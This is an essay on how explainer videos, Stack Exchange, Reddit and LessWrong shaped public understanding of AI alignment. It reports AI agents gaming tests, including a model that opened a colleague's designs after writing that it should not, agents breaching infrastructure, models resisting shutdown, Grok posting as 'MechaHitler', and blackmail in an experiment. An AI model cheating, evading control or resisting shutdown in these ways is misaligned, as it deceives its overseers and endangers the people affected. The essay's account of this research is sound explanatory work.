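# How Online Videos and Question-and-Answer Forums Shaped Understanding of AI Alignment

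## What are alignment problems, and where do newcomers meet them?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An assistant that pursues the wrong goal is less useful, and some researchers think a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm. Universities and AI companies publish papers on the subject, but many newcomers, whether or not they went on to work on it, first came across it in a YouTube video, an answer on a question-and-answer site or a forum thread.

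People worried about alignment before it had that name. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, credit the name to a 2014 paper that Soares co-wrote on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

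### What alignment covers

The word "intend" is imprecise. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome. A 31-hour trip with three changes would follow the instruction but probably not the intention. The traveller may also have an unstated preference for mornings, it may be in their interest not to spend the money at all, and they may hold values that bear on whether to fly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes these five possible targets of alignment from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. People in a comment thread can argue without noticing that they have different targets in mind.

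Researchers also often disagree about what they are trying to align, according to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). On one conception, an AI system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, so aligning it is nearly the same as making it better at its job. Worrying about the long-term goals of a future system is a different concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors, includes behaviour, goals and values in its glossary entry for alignment, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Nearly all the classic thought experiments that newcomers meet, however, are about goals.

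Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. People can believe this risk is serious and doubt that alignment is hard, or the reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for AI systems to escape human control permanently: the capability to undermine that control, a propensity to use the capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Misalignment mainly affects propensity, and it is not the only source of it, because a person could also direct a system to undermine control. Experts differ widely on how likely these outcomes are. Some find extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

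In February 2026 the same report judged that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control. Such judgments go out of date quickly. By September, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) could cite an incident in which AI agents, running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation, compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company. The incident fell far short of humanity losing control, but it was not hypothetical.

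### The ideas behind most explanations

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, not wisdom or decency. A locksmith's skill, for example, can let a family back into its house or let a burglar in, and more skill does not make the burglary less likely. The thesis also covers goals very unlike human ones. Bostrom's examples were an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that aims for as many paperclips as possible.

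The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what could exist, and many online arguments get this wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that orthogonality does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from human writing and absorb human values along with human knowledge. Their training favours answers that satisfy users, and such answers usually have to be both correct and good. This does not refute the thesis, because how one kind of AI tends to turn out cannot show that other kinds are impossible. It is a stronger objection to another claim in Bostrom's paper, that an AI with a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models can produce sensible moral reasoning on request, and few people in 2012 would have expected them to learn this from text with little extra effort.

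Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Bostrom gives an everyday example in a footnote. Nobody has a natural drive to fill out a tax return, yet people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly any of them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument for machines into the example of a chess robot. Its goal is to play good chess, and it can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. The argument doesn't require fear or a survival instinct. By the same logic, an agent has reason to stop people from changing its goals, since an agent with new goals will no longer work towards the old ones.

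Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that popular versions tend to run together: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Each is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents will lack any such competing concerns, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this. Christian Tarsney (2025) takes an intermediate position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim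 that they will, but thinks it has limited predictive use, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that already have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Experiments have not settled how widely AI models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave AI models a series of questions and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted in some versions of the test. According to the paper, most of the results for twelve other models could equally count as evidence that resistance is not widespread.

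Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what was intended. A pupil who copies a classmate's homework is doing this, because the teacher rewards right answers and the pupil supplies them without learning anything. The example comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose researchers had collected around 60 cases from AI systems. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks, so it circled the same few blocks and never finished the race. Clips of such behaviour are short and funny and need no mathematics, so they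 suit a video well.

Phan and colleagues tested nine current AI agents on tasks that called for honest effort, most of which included a planted way to cheat. In one task, agents had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but they could also open a file containing the coordinates. Overall scores ranged from about 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 78% for Grok 4.7. These are only rough rates of cheating, because each score averages ten categories, one of which measures flattery of the user's opinions. A low score also shows only that an agent passed up the particular temptations the researchers chose.

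One of their cases bears on the idea that language models take in values along with knowledge, because the model stated a norm and then broke it. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had to design a protein and failed seven checks in a row. It then found a colleague's finished designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next step.

An AI can learn a bad goal even when its objective is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to reach that spot rather than to collect the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and newcomers often confuse it with specification gaming.

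### Before the mass audience

For years these ideas circulated mostly in long essays, among people who liked reading them. One that readers still cite is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which Yudkowsky published in November 2007 on a group blog about human rationality. In 2009 his essays there became the core of LessWrong, a forum he founded. In the 2007 essay, he imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes whatever its owner specifies come true by resetting time until it happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so you specify that she should end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and her body flies out at great speed. You could add a rule against explosions, but then she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You would have to keep adding rules forever, because what you want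 for your mother depends on nearly everything you value. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to include an entire human morality.

Papers by Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 put the arguments into academic form, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought them to general readers in 2014. Close readers quickly found gaps. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, a blog post from July 2014, observes that the book apparently never defines what a final goal is, and that Bostrom's replies to critics of orthogonality rely on the assumption that programmers could give an AI stable and overwhelming final goals. Readers needed both the book and the blog to follow that exchange.

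### How each channel works

In a video, the speaker chooses the examples and their order, and a viewer who gets lost can rewind but cannot ask a question. Video is distinctive because YouTube's recommendation system picks viewers by predicting what they will watch, so an explainer by someone like the science communicator Robert Miles can reach people who had never heard of the subject. A view count is a weak proxy for teaching, much as right answers on homework are a proxy for learning, and a video maker can increase views without teaching viewers more.

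Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange start with a reader's question, such as why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. Other users write answers, usually short ones, and those with the most votes rise to the top. Later visitors often arrive from a search engine with the same question, read the top answer and leave. This format works well for objections that can be answered briefly, but poorly for questions that depend on what someone means by a term like "goal". Votes reflect what readers found convincing, and those readers may be newcomers themselves.

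Discussion forums have regulars, and on LessWrong some may have been arguing with each other for a decade. A post there can run to many thousands of words, and its comments can run longer still. Posts also build on earlier ones. For example, later posts and comments have linked to Yudkowsky's essay on wishes since 2007, and new links were still appearing in 2026. A newcomer who stays can get corrections from people who know the literature, which no video offers. But the forum has a private vocabulary, and its users are rather alike. Of the 558 who answered its 2023 survey, three quarters were cisgender men and most were between 25 and 35. Reddit falls somewhere between videos and forums like LessWrong. What people see there depends on votes, and threads can run long, but most readers abandon them within a day or so.

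### Hearing of it, understanding it, working on it

Claims about the influence of these channels often confuse awareness, understanding and recruitment. Awareness means a person has heard of the problem. Understanding means they can state the argument correctly and apply it to a case they haven't seen. Recruitment means they go to work in research, policy or support roles in the AI safety field, the people and organisations working on alignment and related risks.

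An idea can be widely known but poorly understood. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay on wishes, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He insists that the essay is about how complex those values are, and so about how much it takes to make a machine want them. A machine might understand them perfectly and not care. Yudkowsky is a party to this dispute, and his account of it is not neutral. Still, even people interested enough to cite the essay came away with incompatible ideas of what its short story about a burning building was for.

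People can also understand an argument without agreeing with it. Thorstad can set out the argument from power-seeking premise by premise, better than most of its supporters, yet he rejects it. A survey that treats belief in AI risk as comprehension would underestimate his understanding. Nor does understanding lead to a job. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew grasped the chess-robot argument and explained it to friends, while adults at some of his lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

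Recruitment is the hardest of these to trace to a cause. A LessWrong user called quinesie described following a link to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Yudkowsky, then following further links to the forum, reading there for a while without an account, and signing up to comment on the essay about wishes. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through that story. If such a reader later takes a job in AI safety, they may name the Harry Potter story when a survey asks about first exposure, meaning where they first heard of the subject, and the essay when a survey asks what persuaded them. Neither answer gives the counterfactual effect, the difference between what the reader did and what they would have done had they never clicked the link.

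## How did explainer videos come to teach alignment?

Robert Miles read essays about AI safety before he made videos about it. He studied computer science at the University of Nottingham, and Yudkowsky's writing convinced him to take AI safety seriously, according to the notes for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, an episode of the AGI Show podcast recorded in November 2023. His first videos appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel where computer scientists, many of them from Nottingham, explain a topic on camera for about ten minutes. The example that made him known had also first appeared in writing.

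### The stamp collector

In Computerphile's eight-minute video *Deadly Truth of General AI*, released on 17 June 2015, Miles asks viewers to imagine a stamp collector who builds a machine to enlarge his collection. The machine has an internet connection for one year and a model of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of any data it sends. For every possible sequence of data, it predicts how many stamps the collector would have at the end of the year. It then sends the sequence that it predicts will yield the most stamps.

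In symbols, if S(a) is the number of stamps the machine predicts from action a, it takes the action for which S(a) is largest. That is the entire design. Here it is at work on six possible actions, with invented numbers throughout:

| Action | Predicted stamps after a year (invented) | Harm to people (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | None |
| Bid for stamps on eBay | 5,000 | Some collectors lose auctions |
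| Trick collectors into posting their albums | 3 million | Thousands lose their collections |
| Spread a virus that makes the world's printers print stamps | 40 billion | Computers fail everywhere, but nobody dies |
| Turn everything that contains carbon into stamps, people included | 900 trillion | Everyone dies |
| Change its own stamp counter to read "infinity" | 0 | None |

The machine turns everyone into stamps because its rule is based only on the number of stamps. The column on harm is there for the reader, and the machine doesn't use it. Miles's own version escalates in much the same way, from eBay to hijacked printers to the observation that people, like stamps, contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen.

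The worst action ranks highest because only so many stamps are for sale. Past a certain point, the machine can get more only by taking things that people are using for something else. The machine is more dangerous when it can consider more options. A weaker machine that could consider only the first three actions would stop at fraud.

An obvious fix is to penalize the machine for harm. Suppose its designer deducts 10,000 stamps for every death. Killing eight billion people then loses the machine 80 trillion stamps but leaves it with 820 trillion, so it kills them anyway. At a million stamps per death, the penalty is 8,000 trillion, so the machine spares everyone and releases the printer virus instead. The designer then needs a penalty for broken computers, and then another for stolen albums. The owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had the same problem at the burning building.

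The last action in the table addresses a common objection, that such a machine would just change its own counter. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) describes a robot that uses its senses to build a model of the world and picks whichever action leads to the most stamps in that model. Changing the counter adds no stamps to the prediction, so the robot has no reason to do it. But a machine designed to maximise the reading on the counter would change it, leaving the collector with no stamps.

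The idea is older than either version. Nick Hay, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a short article called "The Stamp Collecting Device", which the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, quotes at length. The article probably dates from 2007, though the biography gives no year. Hay's device is also online for one year. It uses a model of the universe to predict how many stamps would result from every possible sequence of data packets, then sends the sequence that would produce the most. Miles's machine is so similar that the video almost certainly draws on Hay's article, directly or through a retelling.

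Hay wrote the story of the collector's device to stop readers from imagining a person inside the machine. Hay considers the objection that the device would realise it wasn't doing what the collector had in mind, and replies that we have the complete design and can check: "It doesn't ask itself questions. It doesn't think at all." Computerphile's description gives the 2015 video the same purpose, to warn against assuming that a general AI would resemble a human intelligence.

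Not everyone took that lesson from it. In a Twitter thread, Dalcol (2021) called thought experiments designed to make people afraid of AI "bizarre" and suggested that some of these beliefs could be self-fulfilling. Dalcol summarized the story as one in which the AI starts with a simple goal "but then it becomes a murder machine". The machine doesn't change in the story, though many viewers probably remember it as turning bad. The rule that leads it to choose the catastrophe would also have it bid on eBay if that were the best it could do.

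Nobody could build this machine. A typical internet packet holds up to about 1,500 bytes, or 12,000 bits, so a full packet has 2^12,000 possible contents. That number is more than 3,600 digits long, and the machine is supposed to check a year's worth of packets. The example is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. It makes the orthogonality thesis easy to see because the machine is as capable as anything could be, yet its only goal is to collect stamps. The example isn't evidence of how real AI systems choose what to do.

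### One idea per video

Computerphile's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code*, published on 28 February 2017, opened a series on AI safety research. According to the video's description, Miles moves on from the "Killer Stamp Collector" to look for a more concrete example. A later part of the series covered a robot and its stop button. In the same year, Miles started his own channel, where he worked through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, for people with little or no technical background.

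A typical video on the channel explained one concept. The AGI Show's notes list the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and inner misalignment, which is what went wrong with the agent that ran to the coin's old spot. This format suited people who argued online, because they could answer an objection with one link, but it suited newcomers less well if they saw only one video.

Miles also supplied the word "corrigibility". The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, called it "a term Rob came up with" when explaining a grant to him. Yudkowsky questioned the same claim when he saw it elsewhere, because he remembered coining the term himself, possibly at a workshop. Someone then found a Facebook comment from May 2014 in which Miles proposed "Corrigible Reasoning". Yudkowsky accepted that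 Miles had coined the word, but wanted people to distinguish naming a concept from inventing it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already been discussing the concept, and the name went into the title of the paper that Soares co-wrote.

He chose YouTube partly because it is lowbrow. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he said that people who get an idea from a video or a tweet tend to credit a book instead, because they name the most respectable source they think they can get away with. He admitted to doing this himself. If he is right, surveys that ask people where they first heard of alignment will undercount videos. He offered no measurements, though, and as a YouTuber he has an obvious reason to believe it.

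He said he ran the channel "pretty poorly". Donations and a grant meant he didn't need advertising money, so he could ignore YouTube's preference for frequent uploads. He wanted each video to be the best available on its subject, and he often abandoned videos partway through. He also worried that viewers who enjoyed the videos had nowhere to go next. In 2021 he was building a chat community for them, with a bot named Stampy, after the stamp collector, that fetched questions from the YouTube comments.

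### Counting Miles's audience

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund said Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views on his own channel, while his Computerphile videos often passed 100,000. By 2020 Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the fund's grant, thought the average on Miles's channel had risen about fivefold, to 100,000. Part of that rise may have come from old videos continuing to collect views. Habryka also wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people introduced to alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. He had no survey to support that figure, and he gave it while justifying a grant.

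By November 2023, according to the AGI Show, the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views. Greenberg had said two years earlier that some of Miles's videos had close to a million views, so he was presumably referring to videos on Computerphile.

Views are a poor unit for comparing channels because they don't show how long people watched. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (2025) instead used viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one person watching one minute of video. It estimated these by multiplying each video's views by its length and assuming that the average viewer watches a third of the video. This gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes for Miles's channel.

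Miles replied with better data. YouTube's records showed that viewers had watched his channel for 773,130 hours, or 46.4 million minutes. He then had a version of the same script run on his Computerphile videos, which added another 97.3 million minutes, for a total of about 144 million. About two-thirds of the viewing time was on Computerphile, so a count of his own channel alone misses most of his audience.

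Only the 46.4 million figure is a measurement. It is higher than the script's 31.6 million, which suggests that people watched nearly half of each video on his channel, rather than the assumed third. If Computerphile's viewers also watched nearly half, the total would be nearer 190 million. But a third can also be too high an estimate. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, commented that viewers of his most popular podcasts watch only about 12% of them on average.

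For the same comparison, its author asked around 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, which the author found surprising given his view counts. Trazzi thought this was because Miles was the earliest and is one of the few who show their faces. Both reasons could be true, but the responses are weak evidence about the general public, since most of the people asked already knew what an AI safety YouTuber was.

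### Stages and cartoons

Meanwhile, other speakers tried to explain the whole subject in a single talk. Bostrom gave a TED talk about superintelligence in 2015, the writer Sam Harris gave one about losing control of AI in 2016, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave one in 2017 proposing a way to make AI safer. A TED talk is too short to build up concepts one by one, as a series can, so a speaker has to choose between explaining how the problem arises and explaining why it matters.

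Yudkowsky focused on the stakes in his 2023 TED talk. He had six minutes and no slides, and had learned only the previous Friday that he was needed. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he describes alignment as shaping the preferences and behaviour of a powerful artificial mind "such that it does not kill everyone". This is much narrower than the usual meaning. Someone who learned the word from this talk would not think of a chatbot that flatters its users as an alignment problem, although many researchers do.

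General science channels could reach people who would never have searched for the topic. Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos, had about 24 million subscribers to its English channel in July 2025, plus about two million each for its German and Spanish ones. Those figures come from a comment under *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), a career advice charity's announcement of a new channel. Kurzgesagt made a video about superintelligent AI in 2024, *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, but most of its videos are about other subjects, such as black holes or the immune system, so its viewers get only one good introduction to the topic.

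Rational Animations, which began in 2021, brought a similar cartoon style to ideas from LessWrong and effective altruism. Miles narrates many of its videos, and many of the scripts began as essays, including Yudkowsky's essay on wishes. *Will AI kill everyone*, which jai adapted from his own article, is about the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI. Another, Yoshua Bengio, published a blog post that month on how rogue AIs might arise.

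Viewers can check the stamp collector's reasoning themselves, but they have to take the prizewinners' opinions in the script on trust, and the third winner, Yann LeCun, has often said that such fears are misplaced. Citing prizewinners is a good way to show that serious people have these fears, but it can't show viewers why they have them.

The channel later made a video, *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, with the campaign group ControlAI, and ended it by asking viewers to support the group's work. Under the LessWrong announcement, *RA x ControlAI video*, a reader objected that an educational channel shouldn't stake its viewers' trust on one organisation. The reader had reservations about ControlAI in particular but would have objected to other groups too. In reply, the channel conceded that general advice on what to do would probably have aged better.

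Fiction also found an audience. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film in which television writers try to come up with a plot about superintelligence, drew about 507,000 views. The film presents the arguments through a quarrel in the writers' room, where the characters raise the usual objections and answer them.

### From lessons to stories

80,000 Hours, the career charity, had spent more than a decade producing articles, newsletters and what it called "extremely lengthy podcasts". On 9 July 2025 it published *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), the first long video on its new channel, AI in Context. The host, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and the producer came from film. The video retells "AI 2027", a scenario that a group of forecasters had published that April. In it, AI transforms the world within a few years, while companies and countries race each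 other and people lose control of the systems they built. Floyd moves pieces around a board as the events unfold.

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 178,000 by its third day. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) reports that by late December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million watch hours, and that the average viewer saw 29% of it. (The table there is dated December 2024, which must be a misprint, as the video did not exist yet.) About 197,000 people had subscribed to the channel because of the video. In March, Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that it had recently passed 10 million views.

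The 29% figure sounds low, but long videos lose more people along the way. Dividing the watch hours by the views gives a little over nine minutes per view, longer than the whole of the stamp collector video. Nobody can tell from an average how many people reached the end. Converted to viewer-minutes, one video from a new channel had in under six months come close to everything Miles had made for Computerphile:

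| Videos | Viewer-minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Miles's own channel, to 2025 | 46 million | YouTube's records, reported by Miles |
| Miles on Computerphile, to 2025 | 97 million | Estimate from views and video length |
| The "AI 2027" video, July to December 2025 | 84 million | 1.4 million watch hours |
| The "MechaHitler" video, to December 2025 | 25 million | 419,000 watch hours |

"MechaHitler" was the channel's second long video. In July 2025 Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, began posting as a sexually harassing Nazi troll that called itself MechaHitler. 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* introduced the video to readers who had missed the incident. This time the team used a real event to explain how a company can lose control of a model's behaviour. The video had 2.7 million views by late December and more than 3 million by March 2026.

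These counts may be hard to compare with later ones. In August 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reported that YouTube had announced a change to how it counts views. A later jump in a channel's numbers could come from the new counting method.

The team credited the first video's success to its presenter, its production and a story that gave people a reason to keep watching. The charity also told its 500,000 newsletter subscribers about the video, which helped at the start. But the share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time, so the people YouTube found were keener to watch it than the charity's own readers.

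Timing surely mattered as well. *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*, a forum post about these hits, pointed to a video from Drew Spartz's channel AI Species that reached 8 million views in three weeks, and asked how much of this was due to talent and how much to public interest in AI. Two young channels with different makers had enormous hits at about the same time, so public interest was probably already high. The same team's second video, with the same presenter and a slightly larger budget, drew less than a third as many views, which also counts against a pure talent explanation. The team could only guess at the reasons. They saw no bump in views even when the science communicator Hank Green urged his followers to watch "MechaHitler" twice.

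A video's packaging can change after release, too. 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes making dozens of versions of the small picture that represents each video on YouTube, most of them after launch. YouTube shows different versions to different viewers for about six hours, and the team keeps the one that does best. At least two of its three winning pictures were made after the video came out. The team found that big lettering works and that graphs do surprisingly well. Miles was a perfectionist about his explanations. AI in Context also takes care over its scripts, which technical advisers check, but it has someone watching the video's performance figures almost continuously for the first few days as well.

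The descriptions changed along with the videos. In 2015 Computerphile promised "a simple example". The blurb for the third long video on 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page begins, "A 21-year-old dropout tried to build superintelligence." The dropout is Yudkowsky, who wrote source material for the videos and is now also a character in one.

The change of form makes it harder for viewers to check the reasoning. The ending of the stamp collector story follows from a rule that Miles states at the beginning, so a viewer who doubts it can go back and look for the faulty step. "AI 2027" is a chain of events that the forecasters judged more or less likely, so viewers may find its ending implausible but have no error in a deduction to look for. Some critics complained that the video made no argument, but it could move people emotionally. One person who had already read the scenario said the video moved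 them more than the text had.

The team also seems to have felt that an argument was missing. 80,000 Hours said in March 2026 that the first two videos had been "circling around the central message", and that the third would go through at least one complete argument for existential risk from loss of control. The third video adapts the fictional scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, then sets out the reasoning behind it. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours, and also spoke to Bill Foster, a sitting congressman, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. He tells viewers where he disagrees with the book.

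Combining the two forms is difficult. One commenter liked the production but suspected that the video was too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested it on one. Another couldn't follow how Sable, the AI in the story, had stopped its competitors, or why it was doing any of this. Both were writing on a forum for effective altruists, so they aren't typical viewers. But if people who know the subject can't follow how the AI's goal leads to its actions, which was all there was to the stamp collector example, newcomers may well have trouble too.

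The older style has survived. Siliconversations makes its points with stick figures and jokes. Computerphile still films people explaining things, and titled one later video *AI Will Try to Cheat & Escape (aka Rob Miles was Right!)*.

### Short clips

Trazzi went to the other extreme in the summer of 2025, when he began posting a clip a day on TikTok and YouTube, mostly cut from other people's interviews. He said he had reached more than a million people in two weeks. He thought people need to meet these ideas several times from different sources, and that recommendation systems will keep showing more to anyone interested. He didn't expect a single clip to teach anyone the argument. He said he had himself taken in "AI 2027" first as a podcast, then as text, then through Spartz's video and finally through Floyd's, and felt he understood it better each time.

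The theory is plausible, but the most popular clip Trazzi listed had nothing to do with alignment. In it, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explains that a court could obtain your conversations with ChatGPT. It had 600,000 views. A clip of the campaigner Tristan Harris on an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail had 176,000, and one of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", on how quickly AI could improve itself had 55,000. Trazzi counted the Altman clip as useful groundwork because it shows people that AI matters, but a recommendation system that learns from their viewing may go on to offer more videos about privacy.

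He had pitched the clips as a way to reach younger people who get their information from TikTok, but the statistics showed mostly viewers over 24, many of them over 34, in rich countries such as the United States.

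## What happens to an alignment question on Stack Exchange, Reddit or LessWrong?

Someone who has just watched the stamp collector video may well wonder why the owner doesn't switch the machine off. Miles can't answer every viewer, so this one searches for the question or posts it on a forum, and the result depends a good deal on which forum. On Stack Exchange, other users may close the question before anyone answers it. On Reddit, it might get forty replies by evening and none the next day. On LessWrong, the first reply could come from a professional alignment researcher, in terms the viewer has never seen.

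### Asking on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each on one subject. It grew out of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and the same company runs both. The network's Artificial Intelligence site opened in 2016. That spring, the people planning it discussed whether to allow only technical questions. One argued that the network's Data Science site already took most of those and that theoretical questions alone would attract too few visitors, so the new site should allow both. The site did allow both, and a question about switching off a superintelligence could appear next to one about training a neural network. People drafting an AI site on Codidact, a community-run rival, later wanted to exclude questions such as whether AI should have rights, because they thought ill-informed opinion already dominated public discussion of them.

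The site had only just over 2,200 questions and 3,200 answers in September 2018, when IBM began sponsoring it (Stack Overflow, 2018). At least roughly 600 of those questions had one answer or none, so voting could not pick out the best answer to them.

To ask a question, a newcomer writes a title and description and adds a few tags, such as "ai-safety" or "agi", so that people who follow those topics can find it. Newcomers can't upvote posts until they have 15 points of reputation, which users earn mainly when others upvote what they have written. Each upvote on an answer gives its author 10 points. The asker can also accept one answer, which gives its author another 15 points and puts a green tick beside the answer.

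The wording of a question strongly affects whether it stays open. "Will we be able to switch off a superintelligence?" invites predictions, so experienced users may vote to close it as opinion-based, after which nobody can answer it. "Why would an AI system have a reason to stop people from switching it off?" is more likely to stay open because it has a definite answer, instrumental convergence, that people can explain and criticise. But a newcomer needs to know some of the theory already to see that the second question is better.

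Users can also close a question as a duplicate and link to an earlier one. This saves everyone time if the earlier answers are good, but it misinforms the newcomer if they are years old and wrong. Somebody could still add a better answer to the old page, but they may be less likely to do so once the new question is closed.

The Artificial Intelligence Stack Exchange also has rules about subject matter. According to a copy of its help page, users may ask why people train neural networks on GPUs, the chips that do most of that work, because the question is general. They may not ask for a ready-made model for a particular job, and most questions about how to word a prompt are off topic. The page lists other sites that might take a rejected question, such as Philosophy and Robotics. Few people take part in settling these rules. In *Questions tagged on-topic*, a list of users' debates about the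 site's scope, the proposal to state the rule on prompts had two votes and 34 views.

Some alignment questions end up on Worldbuilding, the network's site for people inventing fictional worlds, where speculation is welcome. *The Challenge of Controlling a Powerful AI*, a copy of one such question, asks how people could control a machine that out-thinks any human. The asker had considered locking it in a bunker with no internet access and letting it answer only yes or no, but doubted this would work because people would have strong incentives to use such a machine more widely. They later added a note explaining that they worried nobody could foresee the long-term effects of whatever goals the AI had, and that they weren't assuming it would be evil. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

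The point about incentives has held up well. Companies now routinely give AI agents access to the internet, because an agent that can only answer yes or no is of little use to customers.

### The green tick

For years, Stack Exchange sites showed the accepted answer first, whatever its score. The asker chose that answer, though someone who needs to ask a question may not be the best judge of the answers. A contributor to *Accepted Answer?*, a discussion on Codidact, called the asker's choice a "super vote" and wondered why the first person with a problem should get one when the page was meant to help everyone who had the same problem later.

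An answer can stay on top after the facts change. In a hypothetical case, someone asks in 2019 whether a language model could write a working computer program of any length. Within an hour, somebody replies that it couldn't and gives sensible reasons. The asker accepts the answer, and it collects 40 votes over the next three years. In 2023 someone else posts a correct answer, but it gets only six votes because fewer people visit the page by then. A reader who arrives from a search engine in 2026 still sees "no" beside a green tick, because only the asker can move the tick and they haven't logged in since accepting the answer.

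In 2021 Stack Overflow stopped putting accepted answers first on its programming site and began sorting by votes alone, which users had been requesting since 2013. The company let each of the other sites in the network decide whether to make the same change. It would make no difference in the invented example, because the answer with 40 votes would still rank above the one with six. The change helps only when the better answer already has more votes than the accepted one. Stack Overflow later added an optional sort order called "Trending", which addresses more of the problem by giving recent votes more weight.

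It is unclear how often the tick misled anyone. Stack Exchange staff had once opposed a special rule for accepted answers that trailed another by ten points or more, saying that very few posts met that condition. But a user of the network's video game site went through a list of affected questions and wrote, in *Do we want to unpin the accepted answer from the top?*, that the answers with the most votes tended to be more accurate and more up to date than the accepted ones. This was one person's reading, and nobody checked the answers independently.

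### Do votes find the right answer?

Voting saves readers some of the work of finding a good answer, because earlier readers have already done it. In *A new WordPress Stack Exchange* (2010), a post on his blog Joel on Software, Stack Exchange co-founder Joel Spolsky compares the network's new site about WordPress, a program for running websites, with WordPress's own forums. The forums had no votes, so readers had to go through every reply and guess which one would work.

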